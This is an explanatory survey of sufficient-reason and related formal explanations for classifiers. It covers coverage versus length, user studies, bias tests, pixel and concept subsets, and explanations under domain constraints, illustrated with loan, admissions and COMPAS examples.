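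A *distance-restricted explanation* gives up the guarantee for inputs that are far from the instance. It fixes some of the instance's values and promises that

f(z) = 1 for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε and zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in the chosen set.

For the instance (7, 7), suppose the distance is the larger of the changes in x and y. If ε is at most 2, neither number can fall below 5, so the output stays positive even if neither is fixed. If ε is more than 2 but at most 4, fixing one number is enough, because with x = 7, y can't fall below 3 and the sum is still at least 10. Beyond 4, both numbers have to be fixed, as in the ordinary sufficient reason. A smaller area of guarantee therefore allows a shorter explanation, and a person who expects only small changes loses nothing by using it.

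With a distance limit, the reader has to judge what counts as close. "Applicants similar to you" is vague, and a precise distance that combines income, age and debt is hard to work out mentally. Ribeiro and colleagues object to local explanations in general because people may misjudge distances and apply an explanation where it does not hold. Anyone can check whether a condition such as "stable job and good credit" applies. Distance limits are therefore better suited to engineers testing how a model responds to small errors in the data than to loan applicants.

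### Rules for choosing

Length and coverage are both easy to measure, and a selection rule can combine them. Suppose the bank tightens its policy and no longer lends to anyone in debt. It approves applicants without debt who have a high income, and applicants without debt who have both a stable job and good credit. A now has these two sufficient reasons:

- {income, no debt}, with two features and a coverage of 0.15
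- {job, credit, no debt}, with three features and a coverage of 0.20

One rule is to choose the description with the largest coverage within a length limit. This selects the income pair when the limit is two features and the triple when it is three. The reverse rule is to choose the shortest description above a minimum coverage, which selects the pair when the minimum is 0.10 and the triple when it is 0.18.

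Either rule may exclude every explanation. No sufficient reason here reaches a floor of 0.25, and a limit of seven votes would leave no explanation for the Republican whose shortest one needed nine. When this happens, the bank or hospital needs a fallback, such as the shortest explanation.

A length limit is probably the better default because it depends on the reader and can stay the same from one classifier to the next. Watson and colleagues cite the finding that people struggle to hold more than seven objects in short-term memory. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) refers to an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which participants were most accurate with at most eight concepts per explanation. The paper scores explanation methods by how much coverage comes from explanations below a given length. A coverage floor is harder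 to set in advance. In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, the average coverage of a rule was 28.6% for one model of loan defaults but only 1.1% for a neural network that predicted re-arrest. A floor of 5% would have little effect on explanations of the first model but would exclude the typical explanation of the second.

Another option is to keep every undominated condition instead of fixing a limit or a floor. One condition dominates another if it is at least as short and covers at least as much, and is strictly better on one of the two. Under the tightened policy, the pair and the triple are both kept. A's full list of values is not, because it is longer than either and covers only 0.06. The list of kept conditions can't get very long, since each length has only one best coverage, although several conditions may tie for it.

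Someone still has to choose from the list, and giving the applicant the whole list may not help. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people misread explanations of credit scores, reports from its interviews that having several explanations did not automatically make clear how their scopes differed.

Watson and colleagues let the user choose the ranking. Their method takes the classifier, a distribution, a set of candidate conditions and a preference order over those conditions. A condition is *τ-minimal* if it produces the output with probability at least τ and no condition ranked above it does the same. With τ = 1, this selects exact explanations, apart from failures that have zero probability. The order may depend on length, on how hard a feature is to change, or on one person's concerns. If A is worried about losing the job, A can rank every condition without "stable job" above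 every condition with it, and the method will return {income, no debt} despite its lower coverage.

Watson and colleagues call the order partial but also require it to be complete, which means that it must rank every pair of conditions. One of the orders in their experiments ranks a condition above another only if its requirements are a subset of the other's. That order can't rank A's two reasons, so both are minimal. Returning both is not really a defect, since the paper presents a ranked list of candidates as an advantage over tools that return a single rule. But the method selects a single reason only if the user's preferences already rank it above the others.

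### Do people predict a model better with broader or shorter rules?

One way to test an explanation is to ask its readers to predict what the model will do next. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2018 with 26 students who had taken, or were taking, a machine-learning course. In two tasks, which used records about income and re-arrest, the students looked at ten of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. In the other two tasks, they predicted how a system would answer 20 questions about a picture, before and after seeing an explanation. Some explanations were rules from Anchors, and the others came from LIME, an earlier tool by the same researchers that approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum of features. The researchers told the students to predict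 only when very confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know".

Each cell below shows the share of cases in which students made a prediction, followed by the share of those predictions that were correct.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One Anchors rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80% / 55% | 89% / 68% | 43% / 100% |
| Re-arrest | 64% / 83% | 55% / 98% | 25% / 98% |
| Picture 1 | 40% / 62% | 72% / 58% | 32% / 93% |
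| Picture 2 | 31% / 68% | 54% / 76% | 27% / 99% |

Students given a rule were nearly always right when they made a prediction, and they took about 4 to 14 seconds over each one, compared with 9 to 29 with LIME. But they predicted much less often. Multiplying the share of cases they predicted by their accuracy on those cases gives a rough share of all cases predicted correctly. That share was higher with LIME in all four tasks, for example 61% versus 43% on income. Which result matters more depends on how harmful a wrong guess is.

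The second rule is the part of the experiment most relevant to size, because two rules can cover more cases than one. Students saw it only in the tasks with records, where the added coverage let them predict more often. On income, the share of cases with a prediction rose from 43% to 62%, but accuracy on those cases fell from 100% to 87%. On re-arrest, the share rose from 25% to 45%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 96%.

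Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught participants hand-written rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants saw two positive examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations. Some explanations merged values that lead to the same result, such as "water or mud" for a flower's habitat. Others left out details that made no difference among the cases in the experiment. Merging values improved accuracy, and leaving out details helped participants answer faster.

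Merging is close to what an inflated explanation does, so this is the best evidence here that a broader condition helps people predict. The result makes sense because a participant who reads only that a flower grows in water can't tell whether mud would do as well. In the paper's example of a shortened explanation, the rule requires spiky leaves, but the explanation can leave this out because every flower under consideration has them. It would mislead someone who later came across a flower with smooth leaves.

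The evidence for ranges is weaker. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. Some saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would alter the model's prediction. The explanation gave either a single point or ranges of values. People who saw ranges estimated prices better than people who saw no explanation, but the study found no significant difference between the types of explanation, although the abstract claims that ranges are clearly superior. The effect was −0.164 for ranges and −0.123 for points (p = 0.079), where a negative number means a smaller error. No group was significantly better than another at predicting the AI's own output, but people who had seen ranges chose to rely on the AI more often than the control group when they had all the information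 about the house. That is worrying if the aim is understanding, because they trusted the model more without clearly being better able to predict it.

The form of an explanation matters as well as its size. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared decision-tree rules with feature weights in a study of 340 people. Weights helped most with a wine-quality model in which the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with a less linear mushroom model. Participants' predictions with rules were significantly less accurate when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them. This gives some support to limiting the length of explanations that people will use from memory. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) also describes an experiment in which people took longer to process rules with more conditions.

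Readers may also draw conclusions about inputs outside the subset, even though a sufficient condition guarantees nothing about them. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) notes that in earlier studies of feature scores, people inferred how a whole model behaves from explanations of single cases. Applicant B, who has a job and good credit but also debt, may wrongly expect a refusal from the original bank after reading that high income and no debt guarantee a loan. A larger subset leaves fewer positive inputs outside it, so there are fewer chances for this mistake.

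None of these prediction experiments varied coverage while keeping the rule's length and style the same. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) varied a rule's support, which measures how many examples it fits, but asked people which of two rules was more plausible, not what a model would do. A's two original reasons would suit a better test, because each lists two values but one covers 40% of applicants and the other 15%. A careful reader who predicts approval only where the rule applies would always be right, but could answer only for the applicants it covers. The experiment would show how far real readers fall short of that, and whether they make more mistakes outside the smaller subset.

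## Which features should define the subset?

Applicant A's {job, credit} has higher coverage than {income, no debt}, but a bank or an applicant may prefer a list of features for other reasons. Explanation tools offer several selection rules with different guarantees.

### Rules for selecting features

The least demanding rule is that no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. Every sufficient reason meets this rule by definition, so each listed feature makes a difference for at least one input.

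The rule matters even for models that people consider easy to read. Audemard and colleagues describe a small decision tree that recognises Cattleya orchids. One flower has fragrant blooms, one or two leaves, large blooms and sympodial growth (new shoots rise from the base of old ones). The tree tests all four properties before it classifies this flower as a Cattleya, but fragrant blooms and sympodial growth are sufficient. An explanation read off the tree's path would include two properties that aren't needed.

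"One or two leaves, large blooms and sympodial" also guarantees the output, and no feature can be removed from it either without losing that guarantee. The order in which a tool tries to delete features determines which list it returns. A stricter rule is to return the smallest sufficient reason, the one with the fewest features, which here is the pair.

Users can also give each feature a positive weight and ask for the sufficient list with the lowest total. If all the weights are equal, this means finding the list with the fewest features. No feature in the result is redundant, since dropping a redundant one would leave a sufficient list with a lower total. But when the weights differ, the result may not be the shortest sufficient list. Under the tightened policy, where the bank never lends to anyone in debt, A's reasons were {income, no debt} and {job, credit, no debt}. Suppose A has to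 show the explanation to a landlord and would rather not reveal a high income. With a weight of 5 on income and 1 on every other feature, the pair totals 6 and the triple totals 3, so A gets the triple.

PyXAI's *Preferences*, a documentation page for a software library that explains tree-based models, lists several ways to set the weights. Users can choose them themselves or take them from a measure of how much each feature matters to the model. The library can also favour features whose names contain common words, because people are more likely to understand them. That is a crude proxy, since a feature called "score" has a common name but could mean almost anything. Bounia (2023) compares several weight functions because users' priorities differ. In *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests*, Audemard and colleagues (2022) found that keeping only the preferred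 explanations can leave far fewer of them, which makes the choice easier provided the preferences are the user's own.

The last rule excludes some features from the explanation altogether. PyXAI suggests this for features that the user doesn't understand or can't act on. If no explanation is possible without them, the library returns an empty list.

An empty list means that the instance's other values don't guarantee the output, so some input that differs from the instance only in the excluded features gets the opposite output. A patient who excludes an obscure blood marker and gets an empty list therefore learns that changing the marker alone could have changed the result. This is much better than getting a list that omits the marker and is wrongly presented as sufficient.

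### When do fewer features mean a larger subset?

Suppose there are n yes/no features and all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely. Fixing k features leaves n − k free, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs satisfy the condition, and its coverage is

2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᵏ.

In this setting, fixing each additional feature halves the coverage, so the smallest sufficient reason also describes the largest subset that a sufficient list of fixed values can describe.

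When features have different numbers of values, fixing fewer of them doesn't always give greater coverage. Fixing one feature that has 100 equally likely values gives a coverage of 0.01. Fixing three yes/no features gives 0.125, which is 12.5 times as much.

Weighting each feature by the number of bits its value reveals fixes the rule when features are independent. The bits then add up, so the list with the lowest total weight has the largest coverage. The feature with 100 values weighs 6.64 bits, and the three yes/no features together weigh 3. For A under the tightened policy, the weighted rule selects the triple, at 2.32 bits, over the pair, at 2.74. When features depend on each other, their bits no longer add up this way, and the dependence can also make a listed feature redundant.

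Counting features is even less reliable when the description can use ranges. A range that contains half of a feature's 100 equally likely values takes only one bit, while a single value takes 6.64, yet each counts as one feature.

### One decision, many reasons

A lender might have ten requirements, each of which an applicant can meet with either of two documents, such as a payslip or a tax return for proof of income. An applicant who has all 20 documents needs only one from each pair to guarantee approval. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons, each with ten features, so asking for the fewest features doesn't eliminate any of them.

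Audemard and colleagues prove that even for a decision tree, the number of smallest sufficient reasons for one input can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. They also give a real case, an image of a handwritten digit with 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. Some of these reasons contain very different pixels, so a reader who sees one learns little about the others.

Other examples are less extreme. PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons*, another page of the library's documentation, trains a 574-node tree on COMPAS, a public dataset of criminal defendants. For one defendant, it finds 15 sufficient reasons for an output of 0 (the definition also applies to negative outputs). Only one condition, on the feature "score_factor", appears in all 15.

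An organisation that can choose between several reasons can give the most flattering one. Darwiche and Hirth describe an admissions classifier that admits anyone with good grades who has also passed the entrance exam, is male, or comes from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, so she has two sufficient reasons, {grades, exam} and {grades, rich hometown}. The college can give her the first and never mention hometowns. That explanation is true, has no feature that could be removed and is as short as the alternative, so neither of the first two selection rules prevents this. Weights make the omission easier, because the college can put a high weight on hometown.

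This is a strong objection to giving only one explanation and letting the decision-maker choose it. Publishing the selection rule in advance would stop the college from choosing case by case, but the college could still write a rule that selects flattering explanations.

Reporting every reason works for Lisa, and perhaps for the defendant with 15, but not for the handwritten digit. It also requires an algorithm that finds them all. Darwiche and Hirth note that some earlier methods can miss reasons because they search only for enough conditions to describe the classifier. In their example, a classifier outputs X when Z holds and Y when it doesn't. "X and Z" and "Y and not Z" describe it completely, but an instance with all three features also has the sufficient reason {X, Y}, which such a method may leave out. If Y were the applicant's sex, {X, Y} would be the reason an auditor most needed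 to see.

A better reply is the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or" and can often be written compactly. For the applicant with 20 documents, the complete reason is "one document from each of the ten pairs", which replaces 1,024 separate lists of documents.

Darwiche and Hirth show how to compute it without listing the reasons. They start from a diagram of the classifier in which each step has the form "if Z, then μ; otherwise ν", where μ and ν are the conditions that remain to be checked. To each step they add a third way to succeed, "μ and ν", which doesn't depend on Z. They then delete every value that the instance doesn't have. In the example above, the first operation gives

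(Z and X) or (not Z and Y) or (X and Y).

The instance has Z, so "not Z and Y" disappears, leaving "X, and either Z or Y". This formula contains both sufficient reasons, including the one that the earlier methods could miss. Each operation takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, however many reasons there are. But someone has to build the diagram first, which may be impractical for a large model.

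Compactness also has limits. Audemard and colleagues doubt that anyone could understand the complete reason when there are a huge number of sufficient reasons with little in common.

They suggest two shorter summaries, the *necessary* features, which appear in every sufficient reason, and the *relevant* features, which appear in at least one. For the orchid, sympodial growth is necessary and all four properties are relevant. Changing a necessary yes/no feature alone always flips the output, so people can use the necessary features to see which single changes would reverse the decision. But a decision may have no necessary features. A's two reasons have no feature in common, so A can lose any one advantage and still get the loan.

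For a decision tree, both summaries take polynomial time to compute, even when there are too many reasons to list. They also help expose a reason chosen because it is flattering. If the college had to list the relevant features alongside its chosen reason, Lisa would see "rich hometown" on the list and could ask about it. So one reason plus the relevant features is probably the best default when the complete reason is too long to read.

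### Testing for bias

Darwiche and Hirth turn the set of sufficient reasons into a test for bias. Some features are *protected*, meaning that the decision shouldn't use them. A decision is biased if changing only protected features could reverse it, and a classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. They prove two results:

- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.
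- A classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature.

In the admissions example, suppose sex and hometown are protected. Bob has good grades and a rich hometown but failed the exam. His sufficient reasons are {grades, male} and {grades, rich hometown}. Both contain a protected feature, so his admission is biased. Changing only his sex or only his hometown wouldn't reverse the decision, since the other would still get him in, but changing both would. An auditor who changed one protected feature at a time would therefore miss the bias.

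Lisa's admission is unbiased because {grades, exam} contains no protected feature. Her other reason still shows that the classifier is biased, just as the reason involving Susan's hometown did.

Both tests also work directly on the complete reason. Lisa's complete reason is "good grades, and either the exam or a rich hometown". The decision test replaces every unprotected condition with "true". This gives "true, and either true or a rich hometown", which always holds, so her decision is unbiased. The same replacement turns Bob's complete reason into "male or a rich hometown", which can be false, so his decision is biased. The classifier test sets the hometown in Lisa's complete reason to rich and then to poor, which gives "good grades" and then "good grades and the exam". These differ, so the classifier is biased.

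The same test applies to the COMPAS tree. One of the defendant's 15 reasons involves only the type of charge, the number of prior offences and score_factor, so this decision isn't biased by sex or race. But five of the 15 include "not female" and four include "not African American". By the second result, the tree itself is biased by both sex and race, unless the inputs that prove it combine values that no defendant could have.

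The test depends on someone listing the right protected features. If a bank marks ethnicity as protected but not postcode, a classifier that uses postcode as a substitute for ethnicity will pass. The exclusion rule can also reveal bias, because a decision is biased if a tool excludes every protected feature and returns no explanation. A college that used this rule would get an explanation for Lisa but none for Bob.

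### When the features are pixels

All of these rules assume that a person can understand the features. A list of pixels may be short and free of redundancy but still mean nothing to the reader.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a form of explanation that many later experiments on images could use, the *sufficient input subset*. The model gives each input a score, and the decision is positive when the score reaches a threshold τ. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set S of the instance's features for which

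score(x_S) ≥ τ,

where x_S keeps the instance's values for the features in S and replaces all the others with a mask, usually each feature's average value in the data.

The requirement for a sufficient input subset is weaker than the one for a sufficient reason, because it tests only one way of filling in the missing features instead of all of them. Take the classifier that accepts two numbers, x and y, when their sum is at least 10, and suppose both average 4 in the data. For the instance (7, 7), masking y with its average gives (7, 4), which the classifier accepts. So {x} is a sufficient input subset, even though the classifier rejects (7, 0). The result also depends on the values used as the mask. Carter and colleagues preferred averages to zeros because zeros seemed to affect the predictions more.

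The search starts with every feature visible and repeatedly masks whichever one lowers the score least. Once everything is masked, it restores features in reverse order until the score reaches τ again. It then sets that subset aside and searches the remaining features for another, stopping when they can no longer reach τ. The search uses only the model's scores, so it works with any model. Masking any single feature in a subset it finds always drops the score below τ.

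The subsets never overlap, which keeps their number manageable but can leave out alternatives. All 15 reasons for the COMPAS defendant share a condition, so a collection without overlaps could include at most one of them.

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to image classifiers. The first tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. For images that three types of network classified with at least 99% confidence, the average sufficient input subset contained less than 5% of the pixels.

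The researchers then kept 5% of the pixels in every test image, choosing them with the same backward search, and blacked out the rest. The results for one type of network, ResNet18, were typical:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
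| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people who saw only the selected 5% of pixels classified 100 of these images with 19% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people who see full images. Their accuracy rose as they saw more pixels.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the edges of the image, away from the object. For a picture of a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

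Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, which networks can use without learning what the objects look like. Their main evidence is the fourth row of the table, but the search chose the pixels using the original network's prediction, so the pixels' positions alone might reveal the class. A new network could learn to classify images from those positions, and the comparison with random pixels doesn't rule this out. The second row avoids this problem because that network trained only on full images. It shows that the network can classify an almost black image, but doesn't establish that it ignores the other pixels in a full one.

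The selected pixels are also specific to the network. Another ResNet18 trained on the same photographs was only 25.8% accurate on the pixels selected for the first. Combining several networks produced larger subsets, as did randomly hiding pixels during training and testing. Hiding pixels raised ResNet18's accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted images from 75% to 80%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by one percentage point. These networks are old, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates for current vision models.

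The study does show that "fewest features" can be a bad rule for pixels, because people understood the images better with more pixels. The shortest explanation also applied to very few images. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and 5% of them is 51. If each pixel can take 2²⁴ colours, only 2⁻¹²²⁴ of all possible images match a given image on those 51 pixels.

A tool could instead favour pixels that look meaningful to people, such as the pizza. Carter and colleagues warn against this because it would make the model appear to work as intended when it doesn't. An engineer who sees sky pixels in a traffic-light explanation learns that the model may not work as intended.

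### Concepts instead of pixels

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* replaces pixels with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". Networks often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their internal activations, the numbers they compute between the image and the output. The paper finds these directions with CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in one shared space. Captions that mention harbours give a direction for "harbour" in CLIP's space, and a fitted linear map translates between that space and the vision model's own.

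An explanation is then a minimal set of concepts that keeps the prediction the same when the others are erased from the image's activations. The paper compares three ways of erasing a concept. Its own method, Ortho, sets the activations' components along the erased directions to zero and preserves their components along the rest. SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concepts and drops the unwanted ones. LEACE adjusts the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

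With 150 to 300 concepts, there are too many sets to test them all. The simplest of the three search algorithms tries single concepts, then pairs, and stops. Another uses the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. It proposes a set that shares a concept with every contrastive explanation found so far and tests whether that set is sufficient. If it is, the algorithm shrinks it to a minimal set. If it isn't, the concepts outside the set yield a new contrastive explanation, and the algorithm tries again. The third algorithm takes explanations found for one image and tests them on other images that the model treats the same way, such as all the ships it classifies correctly.

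The searches found hundreds of explanations for many images, but with the right erasure method, five or fewer were enough to cover every image in each of the four groups that the paper examines most closely. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more images than longer ones.

Most explanations contained relevant concepts, according to a language model that the researchers used as a judge. But some of the most widely applicable explanations were odd. For one model, {fairy} and {coal} each explained satellite images of annual crops, and {boat, sausage, wreck, sea} explained images of ships. The model may depend on something irrelevant, or the direction labelled "sausage" may represent something else. The paper suggests that imperfect linear maps may account for the worst results, which is consistent with the second possibility.

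The choice of erasure method also makes a large difference, so a sufficient-condition explanation describes both the model and the erasure method. For correctly classified cars, one search found an average of 548 sufficient sets per image with Ortho and 92 with SPLiCE, but none with LEACE within the ten-hour limit.

The exact guarantee is lost as well. By definition, a sufficient set must preserve the prediction whichever of the other concepts are erased. The algorithms test only the case where all of them are. That is enough if the model is *monotonic*, meaning that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original. The researchers tested this by taking explanations that had passed and restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The prediction survived in 72% of the tests on cars. Across the groups with enough images to test, the figure ranged from 52.5% to 99.1%.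 (Contrastive explanations don't need this assumption, as the paper proves.)

Even a perfectly monotonic model wouldn't restore the guarantee that a sufficient reason gives, because the definition concerns edits to the activations of a single image. If {harbour} explains why the model labelled one photograph "ship", other photographs of harbours may still get a different label, so the explanation doesn't describe a subset of the positive set. It does suggest collecting photographs of empty harbours and counting how many the model labels "ship".

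## What changes when some feature combinations cannot occur?

The sufficient conditions described so far must hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real input has, which can make explanations longer than necessary. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, give the example of two drugs, A and B, that doctors never prescribe together. A tool that ignores this may explain an output with "takes drug A and doesn't take drug B", even though "takes drug A" is enough because no patient takes both.

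A *constraint* is a rule saying which combinations can occur. Write C for the set of inputs that the constraint allows, and assume that the instance x is one of them. The amended definition is

x ∈ S(φ) and S(φ) ∩ C ⊆ P.

Now only the allowed inputs that satisfy φ have to be positive. A *constrained sufficient reason* is a set of the instance's own values that passes this weaker test but would fail it if any value were removed.

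### The loan classifier with a constraint

Suppose that nobody has good credit without a stable job. This rules out four of the 16 inputs and leaves 12, of which the bank approves six. For applicant A, who has all four advantages, the conditions now compare as follows:

| Condition | Inputs covered (of 16) | Sufficient for all 16? | Allowed inputs covered (of 12) | Sufficient for the 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
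| Credit | 8 | no | 4 | yes |
| Job, credit | 4 | yes | 4 | yes, but "job" is redundant |
| Income, no debt | 4 | yes | 3 | yes |

{credit} covers the same four allowed inputs as {job, credit}, so A's constrained sufficient reasons are {credit} and {income, no debt}. Without the constraint, {job, credit} and {income, no debt} each covered four inputs. The constraint breaks this tie by ruling out (0,1,1,1), which {income, no debt} covered.

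The job still matters for applicant B, with values (1,1,0,0), although the shorter reason {credit} is now the only reason for approval and could suggest otherwise. Under the constraint, if B lost the job, B would also lose good credit, and the bank would then refuse B.

### Reusing the ordinary definition

Gorji and Rubin treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. A condition is then sufficient if every input that satisfies it is either positive or undefined. This amounts to counting every impossible input as positive, which turns the classifier into the formula "if the constraint holds, then the classifier's output is positive". The constrained sufficient reasons are exactly the ordinary sufficient reasons of this formula, so existing algorithms can find them.

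Counting impossible inputs as negative makes explanations longer. A's reasons would become {job, credit} and {job, income, no debt}, because {income, no debt} also covers the impossible applicant (0,1,1,1), who would count as negative.

Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary sufficient reason contains a constrained one, so adding a constraint never makes the shortest reason longer. A constraint can increase or decrease the number of reasons.

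One test used a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries. Age is represented by seven yes/no features, one per age group, and the constraint is that exactly one of them is true. For one patient, the only ordinary reason had four conditions: not in age group 6, not in age group 7, and two clinical findings. The constraint added a reason with three conditions, "in age group 1" and the same two findings. This reason depends on the constraint because, without it, a patient in group 1 could also be in group 6. About 95% of instances already had a reason with one or two conditions. Among the rest, adding the constraint reduced the share whose shortest reason had five conditions from 44% to 7%.

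In a stranger example, a tree predicts whether X has three in a row at tic-tac-toe, and X holds the whole top row. Once the constraint includes the rules that X moves first and the players alternate, one sufficient reason is that O holds the bottom-right square and three particular squares are empty. This reason includes none of X's squares. Gorji and Rubin explain that O can't have won from such a position, so X must have. That also assumes the game is over, which their constraint doesn't require. Even with that assumption, few people would accept one O and three empty squares as the reason X has three in a row.

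### Superfluous, redundant and too many explanations

Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, argue that the amended definition allows explanations it should exclude. They identify three faults.

Some explanations are superfluous. Suppose a bank approves applicants if and only if they have a stable job. Good credit still implies a stable job, so {credit} is a constrained sufficient reason for A's approval, even though the bank ignores credit.

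This fault also undermines Darwiche and Hirth's test for a biased classifier, which checks for a sufficient reason containing a protected feature. If credit were protected, the test would wrongly classify this bank as biased. The test relies on changing the protected feature's value while keeping the others fixed, but under a constraint the changed input may be impossible.

Other explanations are redundant. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that outputs yes for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. If only women can be pregnant, {pregnant} covers only people whom {woman} already covers, but the definition accepts both as explanations.

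Finally, there may be far too many explanations. For example, a classifier might have 21 yes/no features but use only the last, which is true exactly when at least ten of the others are. If all 21 are true for an instance, any ten of the first 20 guarantee the output. That gives 184,756 explanations in addition to the last feature alone.

Cooper and Amgoud address this by comparing which allowed inputs each explanation covers. A *coverage-based prime implicant explanation* is a set of the instance's values that is sufficient under the constraint, where no other such set covers all the same allowed inputs and at least one more. At the bank that looks only at jobs, {job} covers eight allowed inputs, including all four that {credit} covers, so it eliminates {credit}. {woman} eliminates {pregnant} in the same way, and the last feature alone eliminates the other 184,756 explanations.

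At the original bank, {credit} and {income, no debt} both remain because each covers allowed inputs that the other misses. The set {job, credit} also remains because it covers the same inputs as {credit}. A *minimal* coverage-based explanation must also contain no redundant values, which removes {job, credit}. When several minimal explanations cover the same inputs, the *preferred* version keeps only one. For example, if everyone with a stable job also had good credit, {job} and {credit} would be equivalent, and the applicant would get only one. The definition allows either, though the choice may matter a great deal to the applicant.

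Comparing coverage can also favour longer explanations. For the head-injury patient, "not in age group 6 or 7" covers everyone in group 1 and many others. The coverage-based definition therefore excludes the three-condition reason and keeps the four-condition one. Gorji and Rubin reported both because they saw no basis for choosing without further preferences.

The extra selectivity makes the search harder. One counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't sufficient. To show that a condition is coverage-based, a tool must rule out every more general alternative, each with its own search for a counterexample. Testing sufficiency is co-NP-complete, while testing whether a sufficient condition is coverage-based is Π₂ᴾ-complete, which researchers believe is harder. Finding one such explanation takes at most n of these tests for n features.

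### Constraints in a working tool

PyXAI offers these explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees under the name "coverage reasons". Its constraints come mainly from how the model represents the data. PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons* describes a forest that tests three conditions, any of which is enough for a loan: income above $20,000, income above $30,000, and a permanent job. For an applicant who earns $33,000 and has a permanent job, each condition is an irredundant explanation. But everyone who earns over $30,000 also earns over $20,000, so only "above $20,000" and "permanent job" are coverage reasons.

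On a public dataset of credit applications, the tool returned a coverage reason with 473 yes/no conditions. Most of these were overlapping thresholds or alternative categories, and the tool condensed them into nine conditions, such as one feature lying between 4.5 and 18.5. Nine conditions are still a lot for an applicant to take in, though the full list would be useless to them.

Contrastive explanations need constraints too. In an example from PyXAI's *Theories*, Alice earns $18,000 and has never repaid a loan. Without constraints, the tool suggests making "income below $30,000" false while "income below $20,000" stays true, which is impossible. With constraints, it finds two possible changes that would get her a loan: earning at least $30,000, or earning at least $20,000 and having repaid a loan.

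### Checking only a dataset

Often nobody can list the constraints, but a tool can check a condition against a dataset, such as the training records, and accept it if every record that satisfies it is positive. As Cooper and Amgoud point out, this amounts to a constraint that allows only the inputs in the dataset. Checking a condition then takes time proportional to the number of records times the number of features, and requires only the classifier's outputs.

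The resulting explanations may be false for everyone else. One of Cooper and Amgoud's examples happens to use the same rule as the loan classifier, with these six records (our constraint on credit no longer applies):

| Stable job | Good credit | High income | No debt | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
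| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

The bank approved both people in the dataset with a stable job, so "stable job" passes as an explanation for the approval of A, the fifth record. It refused both people in debt, so "in debt" passes as an explanation for the first applicant's refusal. Applicant B, who isn't in the dataset, has a stable job and is in debt, so the first explanation implies that B gets a loan and the second implies a refusal. This conflict can't occur when both explanations are sufficient for every allowed input, because any allowed input that matched both would need two different outputs.

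Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no method can avoid such conflicts on every dataset and also meet three other reasonable requirements. The four incompatible properties are:

- Each explanation uses only the instance's own values.
- Every instance in the dataset gets at least one explanation.
- Explanations for different outputs never apply to the same input.
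- Removing any value from an explanation would let in a record with a different output.

The proof uses three classes, but the result also holds for a binary classifier. Suppose there are three yes/no features and five records, and the classifier labels 100, 010 and 001 as yes and 000 and 011 as no. The only explanation of 100 that meets the last requirement is "the first feature is 1", because any explanation without that value would also fit 000. For 011, the only one is "the second and third features are 1", because an explanation without the second value would also fit 001, and one without the third would also fit 010. The unseen input 111 fits both explanations, one for yes and the other for no.

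Some earlier methods avoid conflicts by leaving some instances unexplained. Amgoud and colleagues prefer to allow unnecessary feature values in explanations, because people may have a legal right to an explanation and, when explanations contradict each other, at least one is wrong. One of their methods keeps only explanations that can't conflict with any other explanation from the dataset. On a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, it needed 14 features to explain why an antelope is a mammal. The explanation "it gives milk" fits every record, but the method rejects it because "it has feathers" explains why a crow is a bird, and the two would conflict if some unseen animal gave milk and had feathers.

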